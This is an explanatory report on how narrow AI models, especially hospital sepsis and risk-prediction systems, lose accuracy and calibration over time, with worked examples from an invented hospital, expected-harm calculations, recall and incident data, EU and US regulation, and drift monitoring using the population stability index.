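*Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) describes a method based on backtesting, which investors use to test a strategy on past prices. Testers pick a past date as the simulated launch, then build the model and choose any settings or threshold using only records from before that date. They test the unchanged model on each later period, plot its AUROC and calibration over time, and repeat this from other launch dates.

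Suppose the invented hospital trains each model on three years of records and gets these AUROCs:

| Training years | Tested on 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2019–2021 | | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 2020–2022 | | | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2021–2023 | | | | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2022–2024 | | | | | 0.83 |

Each row follows one model as it ages. The oldest model lost 0.06 in four years, an average of 0.015 a year, but nearly all of the loss came in 2024, when the hospital changed its records software. Every model trained before the change did badly that year, whatever its age. If testers had only followed models launched on one date, they could have mistaken this sudden drop for the normal effect of a model reaching its fourth year.

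Each column compares models of different ages on the same patients. In 2025, the newest model has an AUROC of 0.83 and the oldest 0.78, so training on newer data raised the AUROC by 0.05. If the newest model had also scored 0.78, retraining would not have helped, probably because the patients had become harder to rank. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) defines "model aging" by the same comparison with a freshly trained model. In its tests on suicide risk, a method designed to resist drift had an average loss of 2.6% over two years and 7.7% over eight.

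The hospital's six wards see about 5,000 patients a year, 500 of them with sepsis, so the 95% interval for each AUROC in the table extends about 0.02 on either side. The fall in 2024 is clear, but a loss of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

### Why a random split hides decay

Developers more often split all their records at random, then train on one part and test on the other. Zhou and colleagues looked at the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that none accounted for time in its tests.

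A random split of the invented hospital's records would put some patients from 2024 and 2025 in the training set. The model would learn how the new software records data, and its AUROC might be 0.84. But a hospital launching a model in 2023 could not have trained it on those patients. Across the datasets Zhou and colleagues examined, models from a random split mostly did better than any model anyone could have launched by the date in question.

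*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports an extreme case of decay. Models that predicted which callers would hang up did well within the period they were trained on, but their AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.38 in a later period, after staffing changes and growing skills had reduced the number of abandoned calls. This is worse than chance (0.5), meaning the models more often than not gave a higher risk to a caller who stayed on the line than to one who hung up. Adding operational measures to the inputs raised the AUROC to 0.715 for one type of model and 0.549 for another, so the short list of inputs seems to have made the models more fragile.

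A random split can also make the wrong model look best. In three sets of cancer records, a neural network had the highest or joint-highest AUROC, but it led simple logistic regression by at most 0.006. When Zhou and colleagues tested the models over time, logistic regression overtook the neural network after 30 years for breast cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 4 for lung cancer. This is some evidence that simpler models last longer.

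Training only on recent years of data is another form of narrowing, and it usually did not help. Recent records worked better for predicting COVID-19 deaths across the United States, where conditions changed quickly and data were plentiful. In the other datasets, models trained on the full history were generally more reliable as they aged, often just because they had more data.

The lung cancer records show another advantage of training on a long history. In 1988 the registry introduced new codes for how far a cancer had spread, and in 2003 it removed them. Models trained only on recent years relied on the codes, and their AUROC dropped when the codes disappeared. Models also trained on records from before 1988 avoided the drop. The Stanford results on broad pretraining, described earlier, likewise suggest that broader training data can slow the decline in ranking performance.

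### Four hospital systems in live use

A backtest simulates a launch, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four deployed systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The models, inputs, thresholds and intended uses stayed the same throughout.

System A predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C helped doctors in specialist clinics diagnose patients, and System D used scans to predict which patients would do badly within 30 days.

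| System | AUROC before launch | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before launch | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope comes from fitting a line between the risks that a system states and the risks that patients turn out to have, both in log-odds:

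log-odds of actual risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of stated risk

A perfectly calibrated system has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. With a slope below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme. For example, a stated risk of 80% has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. If the slope is 0.71 and the intercept is 0, the log-odds of the actual risk are 0.71 × 1.386, or about 0.98, which corresponds to a risk of about 73%.

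System A's intercept had also fallen, to −0.36. The last column below includes this, on the assumption that Kopanitsa estimated the slope and the intercept together. (Some analysts estimate the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1.)

| Stated risk | Actual risk, slope 0.71 and intercept 0 | Actual risk, slope 0.71 and intercept −0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
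| 20% | 27% | 21% |
| 5% | 11% | 8% |

Only about 9% of System A's cases ended in a transfer to intensive care, so low scores must have been far more common than high ones. The bottom row may therefore matter most in practice. When a doctor was reassured by a stated risk of 5%, the patient's real risk would have been 8% to 11%.

In Systems A and B, ranking had barely changed after six months, but calibration was clearly worse. An organisation that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. In System D, by contrast, the AUROC dropped by 0.03 in the first six months.

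### Missing data, late data and the limits of the study

Kopanitsa also looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. When the share of missing inputs rose by one standard deviation, System A's calibration slope was lower by 0.42 standard deviations, and the other systems' slopes were lower by 0.21 to 0.38. Late data was similarly associated with lower slopes in every system except C. Changes in patient demographics had much weaker associations, of 0.03 to 0.06, which could all be due to chance.

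In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. The invented hospital's scope statement requires recent measurements, and its software withholds a score without them. The same change there would have led mainly to more withheld scores, and less to wrong probabilities.

These are only associations. Missing data and poor calibration could both have grown over time for separate reasons. Kopanitsa's combined analysis allows for a steady trend, but each system provides at most about 24 monthly data points.

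Some of the decline may have causes other than decay. Part of the drop at launch could come from the difference between archived and live data. Comparing the first six months with the later period avoids that problem, and System A's AUROC still fell by 0.03 and its calibration slope by 0.17. The systems may also have changed the outcomes they were predicting. If a high score leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient avoids intensive care, the records make a useful warning look like a false alarm. Kopanitsa acknowledges this effect but does not correct for it.

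The study has a single author. It does not name the systems, so outsiders cannot check the results against other evidence about them. It left out systems that the organisation had retrained or whose thresholds had changed, so it may have missed cases where staff noticed a decline and fixed it. Four narrow systems with fixed uses got worse, so a narrow task does not prevent decay. But the study had no broader system for comparison, so it cannot show whether broader systems would have declined faster or more slowly.

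### When the condition becomes rarer

An organisation can calculate the effect of some changes, such as the label shift described earlier, without a backtest. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the share of patients with the condition falls from 10% to 5%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the condition | 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 |
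| False alarms | 90 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/170 = 47% | 40/135 = 30% |

Now 70% of alerts are false alarms, up from 53%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may change if the remaining cases are milder and harder to detect.

The same arithmetic can make a system look much better before launch than it will in use. Developers often add cases to a test set to have enough to study. If half of the test patients had the condition, this system's positive predictive value would be 89%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from such test sets may not apply in routine practice. A hospital should recalculate them for the share of cases it expects and for the lowest share it thinks plausible.

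### How common is decay?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to estimate how fast performance decays in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They simulated launches on thousands of random dates, training each model on data from the year before its launch. To measure decay, they divided each model's later squared error by its squared error at launch. Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

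The 91% figure describes models that Vela and colleagues built for the experiment and left without retraining, not deployed products. Flights and shares account for 104 of the 128 pairs, and these are not independent tests, because a storm or a market crash affects many airports or companies at once. None of the models predicted illness. The 91% also counts slight losses together with severe ones. But the researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes, so some real systems may do worse.

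The individual results are more informative than the total. On the same dataset, a linear model stayed accurate while a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, a change that would be hard to see in an average.

Several models stayed stable in newer tests on medical data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested ten models from 2022 on 430,755 people who answered the same survey in 2023. The AUROC fell by less than 0.002 for every model, and the calibration slopes were between 0.91 and 1.19. However, a standard questionnaire probably changes less than a hospital's records, and one year is a short test.

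Some hospital models have lasted longer. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, models from Hong Kong predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in 2018. A model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data did best, at 0.881. Zhou and colleagues also found that ranking stayed fairly stable for deaths in intensive care, deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant, and findings on chest X-rays. But they knew the dates of the intensive-care and X-ray records only to within three years, which could have hidden sudden changes.

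A model can keep ranking patients well while its predictions get worse in other ways. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports an AUROC of 0.88 on later patients but a calibration slope of only 0.58, although neither the inputs nor the frequency of the outcome had changed significantly. That test had only 152 patients. In *From data to decisions*, a model that predicted deaths from burns had an AUROC of 0.966 in cross-validation and 0.948 on later patients, while its sensitivity fell from 78% to 68%. The 95% interval for the later sensitivity was 53% to 80%, so the drop could be due to chance.

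*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports a larger example, a backtest of six models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. Most of the researchers were from a company that supplies hospital software. None of the models had a significant change in AUROC between years, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. One possible reason is that the kidney injury labels came from laboratory values, while the other labels came from billing codes, which depend on how staff use them.

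At one of the hospitals, the sepsis model flagged 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, only 14% of its alerts would have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The researchers suggest that alerts increased because patients' records had grown longer, giving the model more information to react to. They concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that the model was still as useful as before, but nurses would have had 45% more alerts to deal with. Alert rates at the other hospital stayed level, so neither hospital could have relied on the other's experience to predict its own alert rate.

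### Why past change may not predict the next

A backtest includes only the changes that occurred during the test years. The invented hospital had one sudden break in five years. If breaks occur at random and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from one every 200 years to slightly more than one a year. More patients would make each AUROC more precise but would not narrow this interval, because there would still be only one break.

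Managers may know about a coming change before it appears in any data. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care records in which predictions of death suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. The researchers recovered much of the loss by training on the full history of records and grouping inputs by clinical meaning. A hospital that plans to replace its software or laboratory instruments should expect a sudden drop in performance, even if its backtest shows no sudden drops. It will also need alarms for unplanned changes once the model is in use.

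The size of a change in the inputs is also a poor guide to how fast performance will decay. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) considers a fixed model whose inputs gradually move. Under certain assumptions, it puts an upper limit on how much the model's average error can vary, based on how fast the inputs move and how strongly the model's score responds to movement in that direction. The same drift can therefore harm one model's performance but not another's.

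A new thermometer that reads 0.4 °C too high would have a similar effect. If a model's log-odds rise by 1 for every degree, a patient with a risk of 30% would get a score of 39%. If they rise by only 0.1 per degree, the score would be 31%. The hospital can do this calculation for its own model before it replaces an instrument.

### Zillow's house-price model

Zillow, an American property website, has a narrow model, the Zestimate, that estimates home values. In 2018, the company began using its pricing technology to buy homes, which it renovated and resold. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. Zillow Group (2021) then announced that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by about $304 million, expected at least $240 million in further losses, closed the business and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce.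 Its chief executive blamed the unpredictability of house prices.

Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024) point out in *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* that Zillow's published accuracy figures did not measure how well it could predict resale prices. The company compared each estimate with the sale price on the day of the sale, and reported a median error of 2.4% for homes on the market. To make a profitable offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for after renovation, at a date it did not know. A suitable backtest would have compared the offers the model would have made on a past date with resale prices months later.

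Drift was not the only cause of Zillow's losses. Competitors that bought homes in the same market did not have losses on this scale. In early 2021, Zillow's managers stopped its pricing experts from changing the model's estimates, and the company sometimes bid thousands of dollars above them. It also cut its fee to 1%, so a small error could wipe out the profit on a home. In effect, Zillow had widened the model's scope from informing website visitors to setting purchase prices.

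The model also affects house prices. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, found that listings and sales respond to the Zestimate, and that Zillow quickly updates its estimates for a home and comparable homes after a listing or sale. If buyers and sellers treat the estimate as a guide, they bring the price closer to it and make the model look more accurate. A backtest on past sales would include this effect, so it could overstate how well the model would predict prices if people stopped following it.

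## Combining the findings into a risk estimate

The invented hospital now has error rates for its sepsis alert, but an error rate alone does not show whether to deploy the alert, restrict it or refuse it. For each hazard, meaning each way the system could hurt someone, the hospital can estimate

expected harm = uses × chance of error × chance that nobody catches it in time × chance that an uncaught error does serious harm

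Serious harm here means a death or lasting injury that prompt, correct care would have avoided. The table covers a year on the six wards, using this definition and a threshold of 30%.

| Hazard | Uses a year | Error | Not caught in time | Serious harm if not caught | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alert misses a patient with sepsis | 500 patients with sepsis | 14% | 30% | 10% | 2.1 |
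| Staff ignore a correct alert | 430 correct alerts | 10% | 30% | 10% | 1.3 |
| A false alarm leads to needless treatment | 4,500 patients without sepsis | 24% | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |

The total is 3.9. False alarms also take about 180 hours of nurses' time, at ten minutes each. Reporting those hours separately is clearer than converting them into injuries. The error rates should allow for the decay expected over the twelve months. For a hazard that never occurred in testing, the 3/n rule gives a high value.

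Some of these 3.9 harms would happen even without the alert, because all 500 patients with sepsis would then depend on staff. If staff working alone recognise 20% of cases late, 100 patients would be treated late and 10 of them would be seriously harmed. The alert would then prevent about six serious harms a year. It would make no net difference if staff alone recognised about 8% of cases late, since 500 × 8% × 10% is roughly 3.9.

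The estimate of how often staff catch errors has to be based on the patients the system gets wrong. Those patients are probably harder than average for people to assess too, and nurses may watch a patient less closely if there has been no alert. In two of the experiments described earlier, people failed to reject between 30% and 62% of wrong AI advice, but neither experiment tested whether nurses notice a missing alert. Relins and Birks plausibly expect people to review a score better than a written analysis, but they give no measured catch rates.

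### Low, central and high values

Each of these inputs is uncertain. The next table shows how the risk estimate for missed sepsis, the largest hazard, changes when one input at a time is varied and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 455 | 500 | 550 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Share that the alert misses | 9% | 14% | 21% | 1.4 to 3.2 |
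| Share of those that staff recognise late | 12% | 30% | 75% | 0.8 to 5.3 |
| Share of late cases with serious harm | 5% | 10% | 20% | 1.1 to 4.2 |

The range for the alert's misses is roughly what a three-month silent run can support. The last two ranges are guesses.

Setting every input to its low value gives 0.2 serious harms a year, and setting every input to its high value gives 17. Neither is likely, because the inputs would all have to be wrong in the same direction. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a better way to combine uncertain quantities. They give each one a central value and an uncertainty factor, u, so that the 95% interval runs from the central value divided by u to the central value multiplied by u. They then draw values at random many times. When the quantities are independent and the calculation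 only multiplies them, a formula gives the same answer:

ln u = √[(ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² + …]

The four factors here are about 1.1, 1.5, 2.5 and 2, which combine to 3.4. The 95% interval for missed sepsis therefore runs from about 0.6 to 7 serious harms a year.

More than half of this uncertainty comes from how often staff recognise the missed patients late, and about a tenth comes from the alert's miss rate. Running the alert silently for another three months would lower the combined factor only from 3.4 to 3.3. Reviewing enough records of missed patients to lower the factor for late recognition from 2.5 to 1.5 would bring the combined factor down to 2.5. Many organisations would choose the silent run because it is easier.

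### Deploy, restrict or refuse

The decision depends on the difference between working with the alert and without it. The chance that a late case leads to serious harm affects both options, so it matters less here than in the table. If staff recognise 75% of the missed patients late (the high value), the break-even point rises from 8% to 14%.

Suppose the hospital reviews last year's records to find out how often its staff were late without an alert. If the rate is 20%, the alert does more good than harm even on the pessimistic assumption, and the hospital can deploy it. If the rate is 5%, the alert would probably make things worse. A rate of 12% falls between the two break-even points, so the hospital should restrict the alert to a pilot that measures how staff respond.

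A hospital's total can be acceptable even when the risk to one group is not. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the patients, and the alert misses 24% of its sepsis cases and 13% of everyone else's. The overall miss rate is still 14%, so the total doesn't change. But missed alerts would lead to 72 serious harms per 10,000 sepsis patients in the minority, compared with 39 per 10,000 among other patients. If staff were also slower to recognise sepsis in the minority, and were late for 45% of its missed cases, the minority's figure would rise to 108, while the hospital's total would rise only from 3.9 to 4.1.

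The hospital therefore needs a separate limit on each group's risk, such as 1.5 times the average. The minority's risk of 72 is 1.7 times the average of 42, so the alert would fail this limit although it passes on the total. The hospital could lower the threshold for every patient, schedule extra checks on patients without an alert, or wait for a better model. It should not treat the benefit to other patients as offsetting the minority's excess risk.

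### Halving the scope

If the hospital permits the alert on only three of its six wards, the number of patients with sepsis halves to 250, and the expected harm from all three hazards halves from 3.9 to 2.0.

The test data would also halve, because three months of silent running on three wards would include about 62 patients with sepsis. The interval for the miss rate would widen from 9–21% to 8–26%, and the combined uncertainty factor for missed sepsis would rise from 3.4 to 3.7. The upper end of the interval for serious harms would still fall, from about 7 a year to just under 4, because the drop in exposure outweighs the extra uncertainty. But each patient's expected risk would stay the same, and the hospital would know it less precisely. Running the test for six months would restore the precision.

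Halving the scope also takes the alert away from the other 250 patients. If staff alone are late in 20% of cases, five patients a year on those wards would be seriously harmed. The six wards would then have 7.0 serious harms a year, compared with 3.9 under the wider scope. A manager who counted only harms involving the alert would see an improvement. Narrowing the scope would reduce total harm only if the alert did more harm than good on the wards that lost it, or if the hospital chose wards where the alert's errors were rarer or easier to catch.

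### What recall studies can supply

An organisation with little data of its own might use published failure rates. In medicine, the best come from recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for comparable devices in general.

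Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a different list and an earlier cut-off date. They counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, or 4.8%.

| Devices in Ren and colleagues' study | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone software | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with a physical device | 239 | 12.1% |
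| With a reported clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information on whether there was one | 180 | 7.2% |

Both studies suggest that untested devices are more likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation as for devices with it, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. Ren and colleagues found weaker evidence after adjusting for other differences. Devices with no information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

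These percentages are shares of products, not of uses, so they cannot replace the error rates in the hospital's table. A device that gives one wrong answer in a million can be recalled, and a much less accurate one can avoid a recall if nobody reports its mistakes. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. This might reflect rushed launches, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or wider use and closer scrutiny.

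The figures do help estimate a different risk, which is that the supplier will have to correct or withdraw the system while the hospital depends on it. In Lee and colleagues' data, 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year of clearance and 8.2% within five years, so 3.4% is a reasonable starting value for a newly cleared product. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), traced half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software. A design fault can affect every hospital that uses the product at the same time, so a group of hospitals with the same alert should not treat failures at different sites as independent.

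None of these studies compares recall rates by breadth of use. Ren and colleagues say they did not examine intended function or risk class, among other factors. The gap between standalone software and combined devices does not isolate the effect of breadth, because combined devices also have hardware that can break. The studies therefore provide no evidence that narrower AI devices have fewer recalls.

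### Incident databases and the missing count of uses

Public incident databases cover more kinds of AI but are even harder to turn into rates. The AI Incident Database grew from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 362 in 2025, according to the Stanford AI Index 2026, as quoted by Globaia, an organisation that compiles AI failures. The database collects press reports, and TIME attributes part of the rise to greater media attention. The number of people using AI grew enormously over the same period.

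*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products have so many users that this could easily be true even if they were safer than average per use.

Even the count of harms can be unstable. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of the increase came from a few 2025 entries that each summarised many conversations.

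Driverless cars are the exception, because companies in California must report both collisions and miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these reports to check how much can be learned from the press-based database alone. They tried to infer whether the risk was rising, stable or falling at each point, first from the database's 75 driverless-car incidents and then from the mandatory reports. Agreement between the two was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An incident database is therefore useful for finding hazards that belong on the list, but it is a poor source for how often they occur.

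The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closest to a comparison by type of use. It sorts incidents by each system's main purpose, and deepfake video generation has the most incidents. But it reports counts without the number of uses, and a language model assigns the categories. No source described here has all three things needed to calculate a rate by breadth of use: the number of uses of each system, a consistent measure of how broad its permitted scope was, and equally thorough reporting for narrow and broad systems.

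Counting uses also requires a choice of unit. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists three candidates for health care: every output of the model, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, and every patient encounter in which the system is active. Suppose the sepsis alert recalculates each patient's score hourly during a four-day stay. The same 3.9 serious harms a year are then

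- about 8 per million scores,
- 2.6 per 1,000 alerts, or
- 0.8 per 1,000 patients.

The first figure makes almost any system look safe. The second is misleading because more than half of the harm falls on patients who never had an alert. A hospital that logged only clinicians' responses to alerts would therefore leave out the largest hazard. Patients are the best unit here, and Santoro argues that health-care rates should also be split by race, sex, insurance status and clinical pathway.

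### Using expert judgement

Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement as the best source of numbers, followed by estimates built from partial data, then expert judgement. They advise giving no estimate if experts cannot agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. An organisation can reasonably refuse a system if the harm could be severe and nobody can estimate its likelihood to within a factor of 100.

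A structured procedure makes expert judgement less dependent on whoever speaks first or loudest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. This records each expert's uncertainty, which a single rating would not. About a fifth of the experts dropped out before the third round. The hospital could run a small version with ten nurses and doctors, asking each privately for low, central and high estimates before showing them one another's answers.

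But experts can share the same bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure and too little to common but dull ones. It recommends treating their estimate as a starting point and updating it with data by Bayes' rule. Suppose the hospital's experts think staff recognise 30% of missed patients late, and the hospital gives their view the weight of ten observed cases, three of them late. A pilot then finds that staff were late for 12 of 20 missed patients. The new estimate is (3 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 50%. Expected harm from missed sepsis rises from 2.1 to 3.5 a year, and the alert's break-even point rises from 8% to 11%. The weight of ten is a judgement, so the hospital should choose it before seeing the pilot's results.

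### How regulators use scope to set risk

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose rather than by calculating expected harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of one, under certain EU product laws. Many medical devices fall into this category. A system can also be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its intended purpose, as it does for certain uses in policing, welfare and hiring. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the duties for the listed uses begin on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, both later than the EU first planned.

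Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if it serves fewer people. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* points out that having a person check the output does not change the category either, because the system's purpose stays the same. Fewer uses and a better catch rate both lower the result of the hospital's formula, but the Act's category is meant to determine who must do a full assessment.

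The Act does make one exception for narrow uses. Article 6(3) exempts a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The exemption depends on the system having a small role in the decision. Amsterdam's Smart Check had one task and 15 inputs, but it probably could not have used this exemption, because the Act excludes systems that profile individuals. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

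US law puts medical devices into three classes based on their intended use and the controls needed to keep patients safe. AI devices are mostly in the middle class, and most reach the market through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an existing device. Lee and colleagues note that this route does not require testing on patients beforehand. A higher class brings stricter review but not necessarily fewer recalls. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade later had serious recalls. Most of these devices presumably had no AI. The recall rate does not show that strict review failed, because the devices that receive it are those that can do the most harm.

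American bank regulators come closest to the hospital's calculation. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It separates a model's inherent risk, which depends on its complexity, assumptions and data, from its materiality, which depends on its purpose and on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Halving the portfolio would lower exposure without changing inherent risk, just as halving the wards did for the sepsis alert. Under the guidance, an accurate model can still be high-risk if a bank misuses it. Zillow's model became high-risk in this way when the company began using it to set purchase prices. The guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions.

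The guidance is not binding, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems. For now, the guidance offers a detailed method for the narrow models that banks already know how to test, but none for general-purpose models.

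### When a low-stakes output reaches a high-stakes decision

Relins and Birks object to any scheme that sorts uses by their stakes, and suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. Even a summary of an incident report, which looks like an administrative convenience, can inform a supervisor's decision about whether a child needs protection. Many small uses can also have a large combined effect if every officer in a force relies on AI to draft reports and condense evidence.

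Bed managers create the same problem when they treat the absence of an alert as permission to discharge. Suppose they do this for 350 of the 3,500 patients who have no alert each year. About seven of the 350 have sepsis. If half of those seven go home and 30% of those sent home come to serious harm, this unplanned use adds about one serious harm a year, a quarter of the original total. The alert's accuracy has not changed, and no test of the permitted use would detect the extra harm.

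The EU's draft guidelines address part of this problem. Arthur Cox reports that they cover linked systems that together serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a risky system into harmless-looking parts. This does not help when staff link systems themselves. Treating every use as high-stakes would catch those cases, but a police force has a limited number of testers, and testing the spelling checker as closely as the face matcher would leave them less time for the face matcher.

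It is more practical to trace where an output goes and give each decision it reaches its own row in the hazard table. Tracing is easier for a score, which software can log, than for text that staff can paste into an email or case file. If an organisation cannot find out who relies on an output, it cannot fill in the number of uses or the severity, so it should class the system by the most serious decision the output could plausibly reach.

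## Monitoring for drift after deployment

The sepsis alert's risk estimate holds only while the alert's error rates stay the same, so the hospital has to keep checking them after deployment. Software can detect a missing blood count within minutes, but the most direct evidence is whether patients had sepsis, which doctors may need days to establish. Banks wait even longer. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, a bank cannot fully check a prediction of default within 12 months until the 12 months are over.

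| Signal | Earliest arrival | Problems it can reveal | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Minutes | Missing, late or impossible values | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Input distributions | Days to weeks | New kinds of patient, new instruments | A changed relation between inputs and outcome |
| Output scores | Days to weeks | A rise or fall in alerts | Errors that leave the mix of scores unchanged |
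| Staff overrides | Days to weeks | Staff who distrust the alert or stop questioning it | Patients who never had an alert |
| Labels | Days to a year or more | Loss of accuracy or calibration | Cases that nobody recorded, and outcomes that the alerts changed |

Data feeds are the easiest signal to monitor. For each input, the hospital can chart the share of values that are missing and how old the others are when they arrive. In Kopanitsa's hospital systems, calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing or late. But these checks would not detect a new laboratory instrument that reads 10% too high, because every value would still arrive on time and look plausible.

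The hospital has to compare current values with earlier ones to notice the new instrument. This comparison is easier for a narrow system with a fixed list of inputs and a single score.

### Comparing new patients with earlier ones

Banks made the population stability index (PSI) popular. Testers divide an input or score into bins, then compare each bin's current share of patients, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

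PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose the sepsis scores fall into three bins.

| Bin | At launch | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a change is very slight if the index is below 0.1 and significant if it is above 0.2. By that rule, the hospital can ignore an index of 0.06, even though the top bin has grown by half. If that bin triggers the alerts, nurses get 50% more of them.

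The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of patients. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the warning levels to an example in a 1994 work on credit scoring, which used 0.10 and 0.25. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of patients, n, roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With B bins, chance alone therefore produces an average index of about (B − 1)/n. The invented hospital's six wards see about 96 patients a week, so with ten bins the index would average 9/96, or about 0.09, when nothing had changed. With a month's 400 patients, it would average about 0.02.

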